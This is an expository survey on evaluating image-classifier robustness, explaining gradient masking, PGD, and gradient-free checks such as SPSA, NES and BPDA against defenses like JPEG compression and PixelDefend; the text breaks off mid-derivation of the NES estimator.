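# Gradient-free attacks as a check on first-order robustness evaluations

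## First-order robustness evaluation and how it can fail

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scores each of a fixed set of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed within a small fixed distance ε of the original so that the classifier gets it wrong. At the usual values of ε, a person can hardly tell the two images apart. Researchers have proposed many defenses against such inputs, but most of the early ones did not work, and flawed evaluations were much of the reason they had seemed to. To measure a model's robustness, an evaluator attacks it and counts the images for which the attack fails. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the model's loss. When that gradient carries no useful information, PGD finds no adversarial examples even if they exist, and the model appears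 robust. A gradient-free attack can check for this because it uses only the model's outputs. If it finds an adversarial example within ε of an image on which PGD failed, the PGD evaluation overestimated the model's robustness.

### The threat model and the PGD attack

A robustness claim must specify the adversary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this specification, called the threat model, into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is usually to cause any misclassification. The adversary's capabilities are usually limited by a bound on the size of the change to the input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice of ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. In a white-box evaluation, the adversary knows everything about the model and the defense,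 except perhaps random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real attackers poorly, but they use them because they are well defined and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

With the threat model fixed, attacking an image becomes an optimization problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it, for a model with parameters θ, an image x with label y and a set S of allowed changes δ, as

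max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is a loss such as the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. They call this the inner maximization, because adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples generated during training) wraps an outer minimization over θ around it. The loss is not concave in δ, so no practical method comes with a guarantee of reaching the maximum. PGD approximates it by repeating one update:

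xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keeps only its sign, so each pixel moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Evaluators usually start from a random point inside the allowed region and often repeat the attack from several such points. An attack that uses this gradient in this or a similar way is a first-order attack.

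The result is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. PGD can only break images that have an adversarial example within ε, and it may miss some of them, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The two are equal only when the attack breaks every such image. Formal proofs give lower bounds, but as Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) point out in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, proofs remain hard to get for larger networks and larger perturbations. Their gradient-free attack, built for networks with the common ReLU activation, reached robust accuracies similar to those of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (another gradient-based standard), and in some cases well below them.

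Trust in PGD had some empirical support. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at widely separated maxima with almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. The conjecture covers only first-order attacks, and they acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. Their evidence also came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't cover defenses that put an unusual component in front of the network.

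### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. It can happen without any defense mechanism. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores (its logits) by a large constant leaves every prediction, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. But the probability of the correct class moves toward 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so it stops moving. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective.

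Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

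Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds; with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This encoding is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against the attack its designers built for it. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real component in the forward pass and the gradient of a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass.

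Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. A defense that randomly resizes and pads each image acts as a slightly different network on every call, so a gradient from one draw may be of little use against the next. The designers' strongest attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 32.8%. Averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced it to 0.0%.

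Vanishing and exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a network in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. The unrolled loop is an extremely deep network, so the gradient through it tends toward zero or grows extremely large. Defenses that "purify" an image with a generative model before classifying it often have this form. Defense-GAN is one example, and it was the only one of the seven defenses to be just partially broken, with BPDA succeeding on only 45% of images.

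Training can produce masking as well, with nothing suspicious in the architecture. Carlini and colleagues cite networks trained against a single-step attack, which can learn to make the local gradient point in a useless direction. Since reading the code will not always reveal the problem, Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms to look for in the results:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
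- Black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradient, do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images, although it could in principle turn the image into one of another class.
- Random sampling inside the allowed region, with 100,000 points or more, turns up adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks found none.
- A larger ε does not bring a higher success rate.

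They warn that the list may not catch every case. It would have caught thermometer encoding, whose designers had reported that adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

### Obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give the gap between measured and real robustness a name and a formula. The true adversarial risk L(θ) is the expected loss when each input takes its worst value within distance ε. The measured risk L̂(θ, f) is the expected loss when a particular attack f picks the input. The model's obscurity to f is the difference:

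Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Obscurity is never negative. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, obscurity equals the robust accuracy under f minus the true worst-case accuracy. It depends on both the model and the attack, and gradient masking is not its only cause, since a PGD run with too few steps also misses adversarial examples. Computing it exactly would require L(θ), which nobody can compute. But any further attack gives a lower bound on L(θ), and therefore on the obscurity to PGD.

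### Why ignore gradients that are available

Gradient-free attacks usually simulate an outsider who can send images to a model and see its outputs. An evaluator who has the weights seems to have no reason to use these attacks, which take a lot of computation. For ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks converge in under 100 or under 1,000 iterations, whereas black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, where a query is one evaluation of the model on one input.

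The reason is that the two methods probe regions of different sizes. A gradient, as Uesato and colleagues put it, gives the best direction for an infinitesimally small region, while a gradient-free method measures how the loss changes over a finite distance. Suppose that along some direction the loss is f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The loss rises with x overall, and the sine term never changes it by more than 0.01. But the derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points, where an attack that follows its sign moves the wrong way. A gradient-free attack can instead estimate the slope by subtracting the loss at x − 0.1 from the loss at x + 0.1 and dividing by 0.2. The sine term changes this estimate by at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.9 and 1.1 everywhere.

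Gradient-free attacks also have the practical advantage of needing only forward passes, so the evaluator can run them on the complete defense, including its non-differentiable parts, without approximating any of those parts. Transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target, also avoid these approximations, but their results are harder to interpret. Uesato and colleagues note that a model with no real robustness can score anywhere between zero and its normal accuracy against a transfer attack, depending on how closely the substitute resembles it.

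Gradient-free attacks differ in how much of the model's output they use. Score-based attacks read the logits or probabilities, and many of them try to lower the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score and is negative once the model errs. Three examples are SPSA, NES and Square Attack. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient by perturbing all pixels at once with random signs. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate the gradient of the loss averaged over a Gaussian around the current point. Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help. If a defense rounds its scores to 0 and 1, small changes to the image no longer change the output, so score-based attacks cannot tell which changes help. Hard-label attacks read only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack, one of these, moves along the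 border between the correct class and the others, rejecting steps that do not help, to find points closer and closer to the original image. Carlini and colleagues consider hard-label attacks much slower but harder for a defense to block by accident.

### What a success proves, and what a failure does not

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by measuring its distance from the original and running the model on it, regardless of how the attacker found it. A randomized model needs more than one run. Against random resizing, Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the model got it wrong 10 times out of 10. If SPSA breaks an image that PGD could not, the PGD evaluation was incomplete, regardless of SPSA's merits. PGD may have failed because of gradient masking or merely a badly chosen step size, and SPSA's success does not show which. The new, lower accuracy is still only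 an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

If SPSA finds nothing new, that is a much weaker result than a success. Athalye and colleagues describe the general asymmetry, which is that one working attack is enough to bypass a defense, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. PGD may already have found everything, or the defense may disturb both attacks. SPSA may also have run out of queries or had poor settings; Carlini and colleagues mention that it has many settings and that they are hard to tune. In 2019, randomized models were the most common class on which gradient-free attacks failed. An evaluator can at least rule out that the attack simply doesn't work by running it with the same settings on a model already known to be weak, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for any new attack.

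Even a success is easy to overlook if the evaluator compares only averages. Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 unperturbed images. PGD makes it misclassify 50 of them, and SPSA makes it misclassify 45.

| | SPSA breaks the image | SPSA fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD breaks the image | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| PGD fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

SPSA can break images that PGD misses even when its overall success rate is lower. Suppose that, on 100 images, a model's robust accuracy is 50% under PGD and 55% under SPSA, and that 10 of SPSA's 45 successes are on images that PGD could not break. Together the attacks break 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40% and the model's obscurity to PGD is at least 10 percentage points. The correct procedure is to take the best attack for each image before averaging, as both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues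 advise. In a real evaluation, Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model with four attacks, and the best single attack left 29.10% accuracy while the image-by-image worst case left 26.93%.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues turned this reasoning into a checklist. They ask evaluators to try at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack, naming SPSA, NES, the Boundary Attack and ZOO (which estimates gradients numerically and then descends), and to investigate the settings that affect success. They also suggest random search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples each. White-box access includes everything a black-box attacker has, so a competent white-box attack should do at least as well as a gradient-free one, and Carlini and colleagues expect very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If the gradient-free attack does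 better overall, they consider that strong evidence of gradient masking. The evaluator should then check whether the images on which only it succeeded have something in common, and work out why the gradient-based attack failed on them.

That expectation of "very few" is probably a little too strict. Croce and Hein observe that attacks with similar robust accuracy may succeed on different images of the same model. One or two new successes in a thousand could therefore mean only that PGD wasn't run for long enough, but ten in a hundred would suggest a more serious problem.

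Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and it did not end bad evaluations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents attacks on thirteen defenses whose papers had all included a robustness evaluation. These attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attackers designed each one for a particular defense with full knowledge of it. In most cases the attackers still used gradient descent, but looked for a loss function on which it could succeed.

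Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, argue that an evaluator can detect the failure without a gradient-free attack. They compute six indicators from the gradient-based attack itself, such as whether the gradient is zero, whether the loss varies erratically very close to the image, and whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps. On defensive distillation, an early defense with a claimed accuracy of 95% under attack, the indicators pointed to unusable gradients, and the repaired attack reduced accuracy to 1%. The approach takes less compute than Square Attack, but it is designed to find known kinds of failure, and Pintor and colleagues accept that a clean set of indicators does not establish robustness. They also describe a simpler check on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, which flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when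 robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks. Because this check compares overall accuracies, it would not flag the invented model above, which has 55% accuracy under Square Attack and 50% under the gradient-based attack.

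## SPSA against JPEG compression and PixelDefend

Two defenses from late 2017 change an image before the classifier receives it, and both leave PGD without a usable gradient. One compresses the image as a JPEG, and the other, PixelDefend, replaces it with a nearby image that has a higher probability under a generative model. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind attacked both with SPSA, reducing accuracy to 0% for JPEG compression and about 10% for PixelDefend. This was the first systematic use of a gradient-free attack to check robustness claims about models whose weights the attacker had.

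They chose which defenses to attack by asking whether each one's original evaluation would have found adversarial examples if any existed. They suspected that it would not for every defense except adversarial training, and in each of those cases a better attack brought accuracy close to zero. Because they looked for doubtful evaluations, the share of defenses they broke isn't an estimate of how common the problem was among defenses in general.

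### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020), which trains a network through a JPEG step, lists the operations. The encoder converts the image into one brightness channel and two color channels, stores the color channels at lower resolution, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The encoder then divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same entry and reverses the transform. Fine patterns usually have larger entries, so weak fine patterns round to zero, which removes much of a typical adversarial change.

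Rounding stops the gradient. If a pattern has strength 37 and its table entry is 10, the encoder rounds 3.7 to 4, and the decoder restores a strength of 40. If an attacker raises the strength to 38, the decoder still restores 40. If the attacker lowers it to just under 35, the restored strength drops to 30. As with thermometer encoding, the output is a step function whose slope is zero between the jumps. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's gradient, multiplies the derivatives of successive operations, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method that perturbs photographs to prevent their use in deepfakes, treats this zero derivative as the central obstacle to optimizing an image through JPEG.

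Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG at quality 75 out of 100 and four other transformations as defenses. They recommended total variance minimization, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the rest, and image quilting, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. They thought these two were strong because they are random and an attacker cannot differentiate them. But in their main test, the attacker knew the network's weights and did not know about the defense. They made adversarial examples for the undefended network, applied the transformation, and counted how many still worked, which is a transfer attack with the undefended network as the substitute.

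Uesato and colleagues reply that making a classifier non-differentiable does not remove its adversarial examples. Replacing a classifier's output probabilities with only its top class makes it non-differentiable but leaves its mistakes exactly the same. There is also no reason to expect examples made for the network without compression to be close to the worst case for a network that receives compressed images.

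### PixelDefend

PixelDefend starts from an observation about probabilities. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each color value of an image from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

p(X) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Adversarial examples had much lower probabilities than ordinary images, even when a person could barely see the change. Song and colleagues therefore tried to undo the change by searching near the input for the most probable image. An exact search is infeasible, so PixelDefend goes through the image one color value at a time. At each step it runs the PixelCNN on the partly purified image to predict the probabilities of all 256 possible values, then picks the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original value. On CIFAR-10 that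 distance was 16 intensity levels, twice the usual attack budget of 8. An unmodified classifier then labels the purified image.

Purification chooses 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values for a CIFAR-10 image, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. Song and colleagues tried to attack the complete defense by unrolling the purification into one long differentiable network and running PGD on it. The gradient vanished during backpropagation, and the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. The attempt took about 10 hours for 100 images.

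Song and colleagues took this as one of three pieces of evidence that adversarial examples for PixelDefend are hard to find. The second was that a standard gradient-based optimizer, started from random points, also did badly at the purification problem itself and mostly made the image less probable. These two observations concern the difficulty of a particular kind of search, and only the third bears on whether adversarial examples exist. The third was their argument that, because the PixelCNN and the classifier were separate models trained separately, a change that raises an image's probability should have little to do with a change that fools the classifier, and it should be hard to find one that does both.

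Uesato and colleagues tested that third argument on a simpler defense from the same work, which uses the PixelCNN only to flag improbable images. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD generated without accounting for it. They then added the PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood to the loss, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The resulting images were more probable than the original photographs, and the detector caught none of them. This attack used ordinary gradients, since a single pass through the PixelCNN is differentiable. PixelDefend's long purification loop protected it from the same attack.

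### The SPSA attack step by step

SPSA, which James Spall published in 1992, estimates every partial derivative of a function from the same pair of measurements. The function here is the margin loss. For an image x with correct class y and logits z, it is

m(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

and the attack tries to push it below zero. Uesato and colleagues start from a random point in the allowed region and repeat these steps:

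1. Draw n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ with one entry per color value, each entry being +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each vector, run the complete model on two images, xₜ + δvᵢ and xₜ − δvᵢ, where δ is a small fixed number.
3. Turn the difference between the two margin losses into an estimate of the gradient: gᵢ = vᵢ · [m(xₜ + δvᵢ) − m(xₜ − δvᵢ)] / (2δ)
4. Average the n estimates.
5. Take a step with Adam, an optimizer that follows a running average of past gradients and scales each coordinate's step by the typical size of its gradient.
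6. Project the result back, so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

The SPSA attack used δ = 0.01, n = 8,192, an Adam learning rate of 0.01 and at most 100 repetitions. It stopped early once the margin loss fell below −5.

The difference in step 3 is a single number, but averaging the estimates it gives over many random directions can approximate the gradient for thousands of pixels. Take a loss with two pixels, m = 3x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (3, −1). In the direction v = (1, 1) the loss rises at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimate is (2, 2). In the direction v = (1, −1) it rises at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, so the estimate is (4, −4). Both estimates are wrong because each pixel's value includes the other pixel's effect on the loss, but their average is the true gradient, (3, −1). The remaining two sign combinations are the same directions reversed and give the same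 estimates. With thousands of pixels, random signs make these errors cancel on average, but it takes many directions to make them small, and the number needed grows with the number of pixels.

In Spall's general formula, the estimate for each pixel is the difference divided by that pixel's entry in v. Dividing by +1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it, so step 3 can use a product. Gaussian entries would not work in this formula because some would be very close to zero, and dividing by them would produce enormous estimates. NES draws its directions from a Gaussian, but it multiplies by them.

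The Adam step also made the attack tolerant of a coding error. Uesato and colleagues released their implementation through CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks. A developer later noticed that the code returned gradients scaled by δ, which made them 100 times too small at the default setting. The developers concluded that this should not matter, because Adam divides out the gradient's overall scale. The same error would have made every step 100 times too short in an attack that multiplied the estimated gradient by a fixed step size.

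### How large the step should be

δ sets how far apart the two measurements are. As δ goes to zero, the difference divided by 2δ approaches the ordinary derivative along v, and SPSA becomes a slow and noisy way to compute the same gradient that PGD already uses. For a smooth loss, this quotient equals the average slope over the interval between the two points, which smooths out small ripples like those in the earlier example only if δ is large enough.

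Consider a margin loss along a single direction,

m(t) = 0.3 − t + 0.05 sin(200t)

An attacker wants to make the margin loss m negative. Apart from a ripple of amplitude 0.05, m falls steadily as t grows, and it is always negative beyond t = 0.35. Its derivative is −1 + 10 cos(200t), which is +9 at t = 0, so gradient descent moves toward negative t. With small steps it settles in the first dip, at about t = −0.007, where m is still 0.26 and the classifier is still correct.

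The two-sided difference at t = 0 is

[m(δ) − m(−δ)] / (2δ) = −1 + 0.05 sin(200δ)/δ

| δ | Estimated slope at t = 0 | Direction of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +9.0 | wrong |
| 0.01 | +3.5 | wrong |
| 0.05 | −1.5 | right |

At δ = 0.05 the estimate has the correct sign at every t, not just at zero, because the ripple can change it by no more than 0.54. At δ = 0.0001 the two points lie on the same side of one ripple, and the estimate is as misleading as the derivative. The middle row shows that a finite step helps only if it is long enough relative to the ripple. One full wave is 0.031 long, and a step of 0.01 does not span it. If δ is too large, however, the estimate averages over images far from the current one, whose slopes may be irrelevant.

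JPEG's steps are a more extreme case, because the output changes only in jumps. The derivative misses every jump, while a difference between two points includes the jumps that lie between them. The chosen δ of 0.01 was large enough for this. It almost certainly refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, because on a 0-to-255 scale 100 Adam steps of 0.01 would move a pixel by only about one level. On the 0-to-1 scale, δ is about 2.6 intensity levels. Moving every pixel by that much shifts the strength of every wave pattern in the image, and some of those strengths will cross a rounding boundary. This δ also exceeds the budget of 2 levels that Uesato and colleagues allowed on ImageNet, so the attack measured the loss at images outside the allowed region. This is permitted because only the projected image has to satisfy the constraint.

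Some experiments on ordinary networks suggest that δ does not need to be chosen precisely. Bhagoji, He and colleagues varied δ in a finite-difference attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a loss on the logits, any δ from 0.01 down to 0.0001 gave about the same success rate. Smaller values did worse because the differences became too small to give good estimates. The choice mattered more with the cross-entropy loss, where the best value was 1.0. However, those networks had no masking component that could make estimates from a small δ misleading.

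Uesato and colleagues also cite a 2001 proof by Maryak and Chin that SPSA's randomness lets it reach a global minimum under certain conditions. They acknowledge that these conditions do not strictly hold for attacks on neural networks, and take the proof only as a sign that finite perturbations behave differently from gradients.

### What SPSA found

For a fair comparison, Uesato and colleagues first repeated the kind of evaluation originally used for each defense under their own conditions, then ran a stronger attack.

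| Defense | Data and ε | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD on the complete model | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradients over many random draws | about 1% |

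ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 15% score for JPEG compression was measured on adversarial examples that PGD made for the undefended network, which scored 0% on them. JPEG compression was already a weak defense, and Uesato and colleagues included it because it shows the problem clearly. They did not run SPSA on image quilting or total variance minimization, and said only that similar arguments apply to those.

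The fall in accuracy is larger for PixelDefend, but the measurement is less exact. Each query to the defended model includes a full purification, so they used only 100 test images, against 1,000 for the other defenses. The sampling error on an accuracy of 10% is then about 3 percentage points, which is small compared with a fall of 65 points. A bigger reservation is that they attacked their own version of PixelDefend. It replaces the value-by-value search with gradient steps, which they found could raise an image's probability if the PixelCNN described pixel values on a continuous scale. They concede that exact figures may depend on the implementation, and the starting accuracy certainly does. Song and colleagues had reported 46% at this ε for an ordinarily trained residual network behind PixelDefend, and 70% only in combination with adversarial training. Measured from 46%, the fall would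 be about 36 points.

Both starting figures come from transfer attacks because PGD would not have worked on the complete model in either case. With JPEG compression, its gradient would have been zero and it would have stayed at its random starting point. The 15 and 65 points therefore measure how much the transfer attacks missed, and PGD on the complete model would presumably have missed more.

SPSA may have failed on the remaining 10% of images because it was not given enough computation. Uesato and colleagues describe PixelDefend's running time as itself a form of obscurity, because a search using more computation might find further adversarial examples, and nobody has run one.

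### Defenses that did not need SPSA

The guided denoiser and random resizing finished first and second in a 2017 competition in which attackers did not know which defense they faced. Neither defense required a gradient-free attack.

The guided denoiser is a network that cleans an image before classification. Its designers trained it to make the classifier's logits on a cleaned adversarial image match those on the original photograph. Their "white-box" evaluation used gradient-based attacks on the classifier alone, although the denoiser is also differentiable and they could have attacked the two networks together. PGD on the combination reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) independently confirmed this with unmodified PGD, which could also make the system classify every test image as a class of the attacker's choosing.

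The designers of random resizing and padding had attacked their defense using a fixed set of 21 resizing patterns, so the resulting images could be specific to those patterns. Uesato and colleagues used a form of EOT that draws a new random pattern at every gradient step, which reduced accuracy to about 1%.

The original evaluations of two of the four defenses in the table missed their weaknesses because the evaluators attacked the wrong model or too few versions of it. SPSA would probably have exposed these weaknesses too, but with much more computation.

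### The cost of estimating a gradient

In step 2, the attack runs the model twice for each of 8,192 directions, so one SPSA step takes 16,384 queries and 100 steps take about 1.6 million. Many attacks succeed in fewer than ten steps, but even these can need over 100,000 queries for one image. As originally published by Song and colleagues, PixelDefend purified 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. At that speed, one SPSA step takes 76 minutes and 100 steps take more than five days.

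To see how much of this was necessary, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA, NES and ZOO on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Before the attacks, it correctly classified 75 of 100 ImageNet images. They allowed each attack up to 300 steps at ε = 2/255 and varied the batch size, the number of finite-difference estimates used for each step. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

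| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image out of 100, so these results give no reason to prefer random signs to Gaussian directions. ZOO is far behind because it estimates the derivative for one color value at a time. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. With a batch size of 256, ZOO makes at most 76,800 estimates in 300 steps, so it leaves about half of the image unchanged. On ImageNet, ZOO's designers had also used techniques to concentrate on important pixels and search in fewer dimensions, but Uesato and colleagues left these out. The comparison therefore shows the disadvantage of working one coordinate at a time but doesn't measure ZOO's best performance.

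The top row matters most to an evaluator because it shows that an undefended network with no robustness appears to have 29% robust accuracy when SPSA runs with a batch size of 256. Undefended networks are easier to attack on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images. All three attacks reduced one such network's accuracy from 94.5% to 0% within 32,768 queries, and SPSA had reduced it to below 5% after 2,048.

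Later users have probably often run far smaller attacks, since those are the defaults in some attack libraries. The SPSA attack in the widely available Torchattacks library defaults to 128 samples and a single iteration. With a learning rate of 0.01, that one Adam step moves each pixel by about 0.01, a third of the default ε of 8/255. ARES defaults to 10 samples and 20 iterations. If either attack fails against a new defense with these defaults, that is almost no evidence that the defense is robust.

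Even with many samples and iterations, SPSA can be too weak. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) used SPSA with 4,096 samples and 100 iterations to check adversarially trained ImageNet models for gradient masking, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. One model from earlier work had an accuracy of 66% on clean images, 64% under SPSA and 56% under only ten steps of PGD. The pattern was similar for the paper's own model, and Zoran and colleagues count the weakness of SPSA as additional evidence against masking in it. This evidence is modest, because an attack that barely affects any of the models had little chance of revealing masking in one of them.

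### BPDA as the alternative

While Uesato and colleagues were finishing their manuscript, Athalye and colleagues published their attacks on obfuscated gradients, which covered several of the same defenses. They used BPDA, which approximates the broken gradient, whereas SPSA avoids using it.

Many defenses have the form f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessing step such as JPEG and f is an ordinary classifier. The preprocessing has to leave the image recognizable, so g(x) is close to x, and g behaves roughly like the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. BPDA runs the real g in the forward pass and pretends in the backward pass that it was the identity:

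∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

For JPEG, the attacker compresses and decompresses the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the uncompressed image. A step may be somewhat wrong, for example because it adds fine detail that the next compression removes. But every forward pass includes the real compression, so each gradient is computed at the image the classifier actually receives, and the useful part of the gradients accumulates over many steps.

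Where the identity function is too crude an approximation, as with thermometer encoding, the attacker needs a closer substitute. Keeping the approximation out of the forward pass matters, because an attack that never runs the real component is a transfer attack. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely, and the one on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

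Athalye and colleagues broke four of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues tested with BPDA. The identity function was a good enough approximation for JPEG and for reducing the number of color levels. They added EOT for quilting and total variance minimization, which are also random, and needed only EOT for cropping and rescaling. Accuracy under the strongest of these defenses fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation its designers had considered. BPDA reduced accuracy under PixelDefend to 9%, practically the same as SPSA's 10%. The two groups used different implementations of the purification and unrelated attacks, so the agreement makes it unlikely that either result is an accident of one team's code. Athalye and colleagues also found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

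BPDA takes much less compute than SPSA. Each BPDA step takes one forward pass through the defense and one backward pass through the classifier, while each SPSA step runs the defense 16,384 times. BPDA also helps with diagnosis. If an attack starts to work once the attacker replaces a particular component's gradient, that suggests the component caused the earlier failure. SPSA doesn't help identify the cause, but the attacker can use it without a theory of what is wrong. BPDA requires someone to identify the faulty component and think of a good substitute, and if the attack then fails, the reason may be a poor substitute.

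There are many good substitutes for JPEG's rounding step. The identity trick comes from research on networks with coarsely rounded values, where it is called the straight-through estimator. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes two alternatives, adding random noise as wide as one rounding interval and replacing the rounding function with a third-degree polynomial, as Shin and Song did in 2017. *MetaCloak-JPEG* applies the straight-through estimator inside a differentiable model of JPEG, so the optimizer can use the gradient to shift its changes into patterns that survive compression. With these methods, an evaluator can run a gradient attack on a JPEG defense using a tiny fraction of the computation SPSA needs. SPSA is most useful as a second check, or for components that nobody has yet learned to approximate.

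## NES and NATTACK against thirteen defenses

An attacker has to fit BPDA and EOT to each new defense. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced a single gradient-free attack, also called NATTACK, intended to work on many defenses without this fitting. Tested on thirteen defenses from 2018 and 2019, it succeeded for more than 90% of images on eleven of them. On six of those eleven, an older attack, which runs PGD on gradients estimated with NES, succeeded for less than 70% of images. The two attacks choose their direction with nearly the same formula, so the result of a gradient-free check can depend heavily on details of the attack.

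### The NES estimator

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, designed the NES attack for outsiders who can only query a model. Let f be a loss that the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin loss. NES does not estimate the gradient of f at the current image x. It estimates the gradient of f averaged over a Gaussian centered on x:

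J(x) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from N(x, σ²I)

The bandwidth σ sets how far the sampled images lie from x. If π(z|x) is the density of the Gaussian, the average is the integral of f(z)π(z|x) over all z. Only π depends on x, so differentiating with respect to x leaves f alone:

∇J(x) = ∫ f(z) ∇ₓπ(z|x) dz

By the chain rule, ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting this log-derivative identity turns the integral back into an average over the Gaussian, which an attacker can estimate by sampling:

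∇J(x) = E[f(z) ∇ₓ log π(z|x)]

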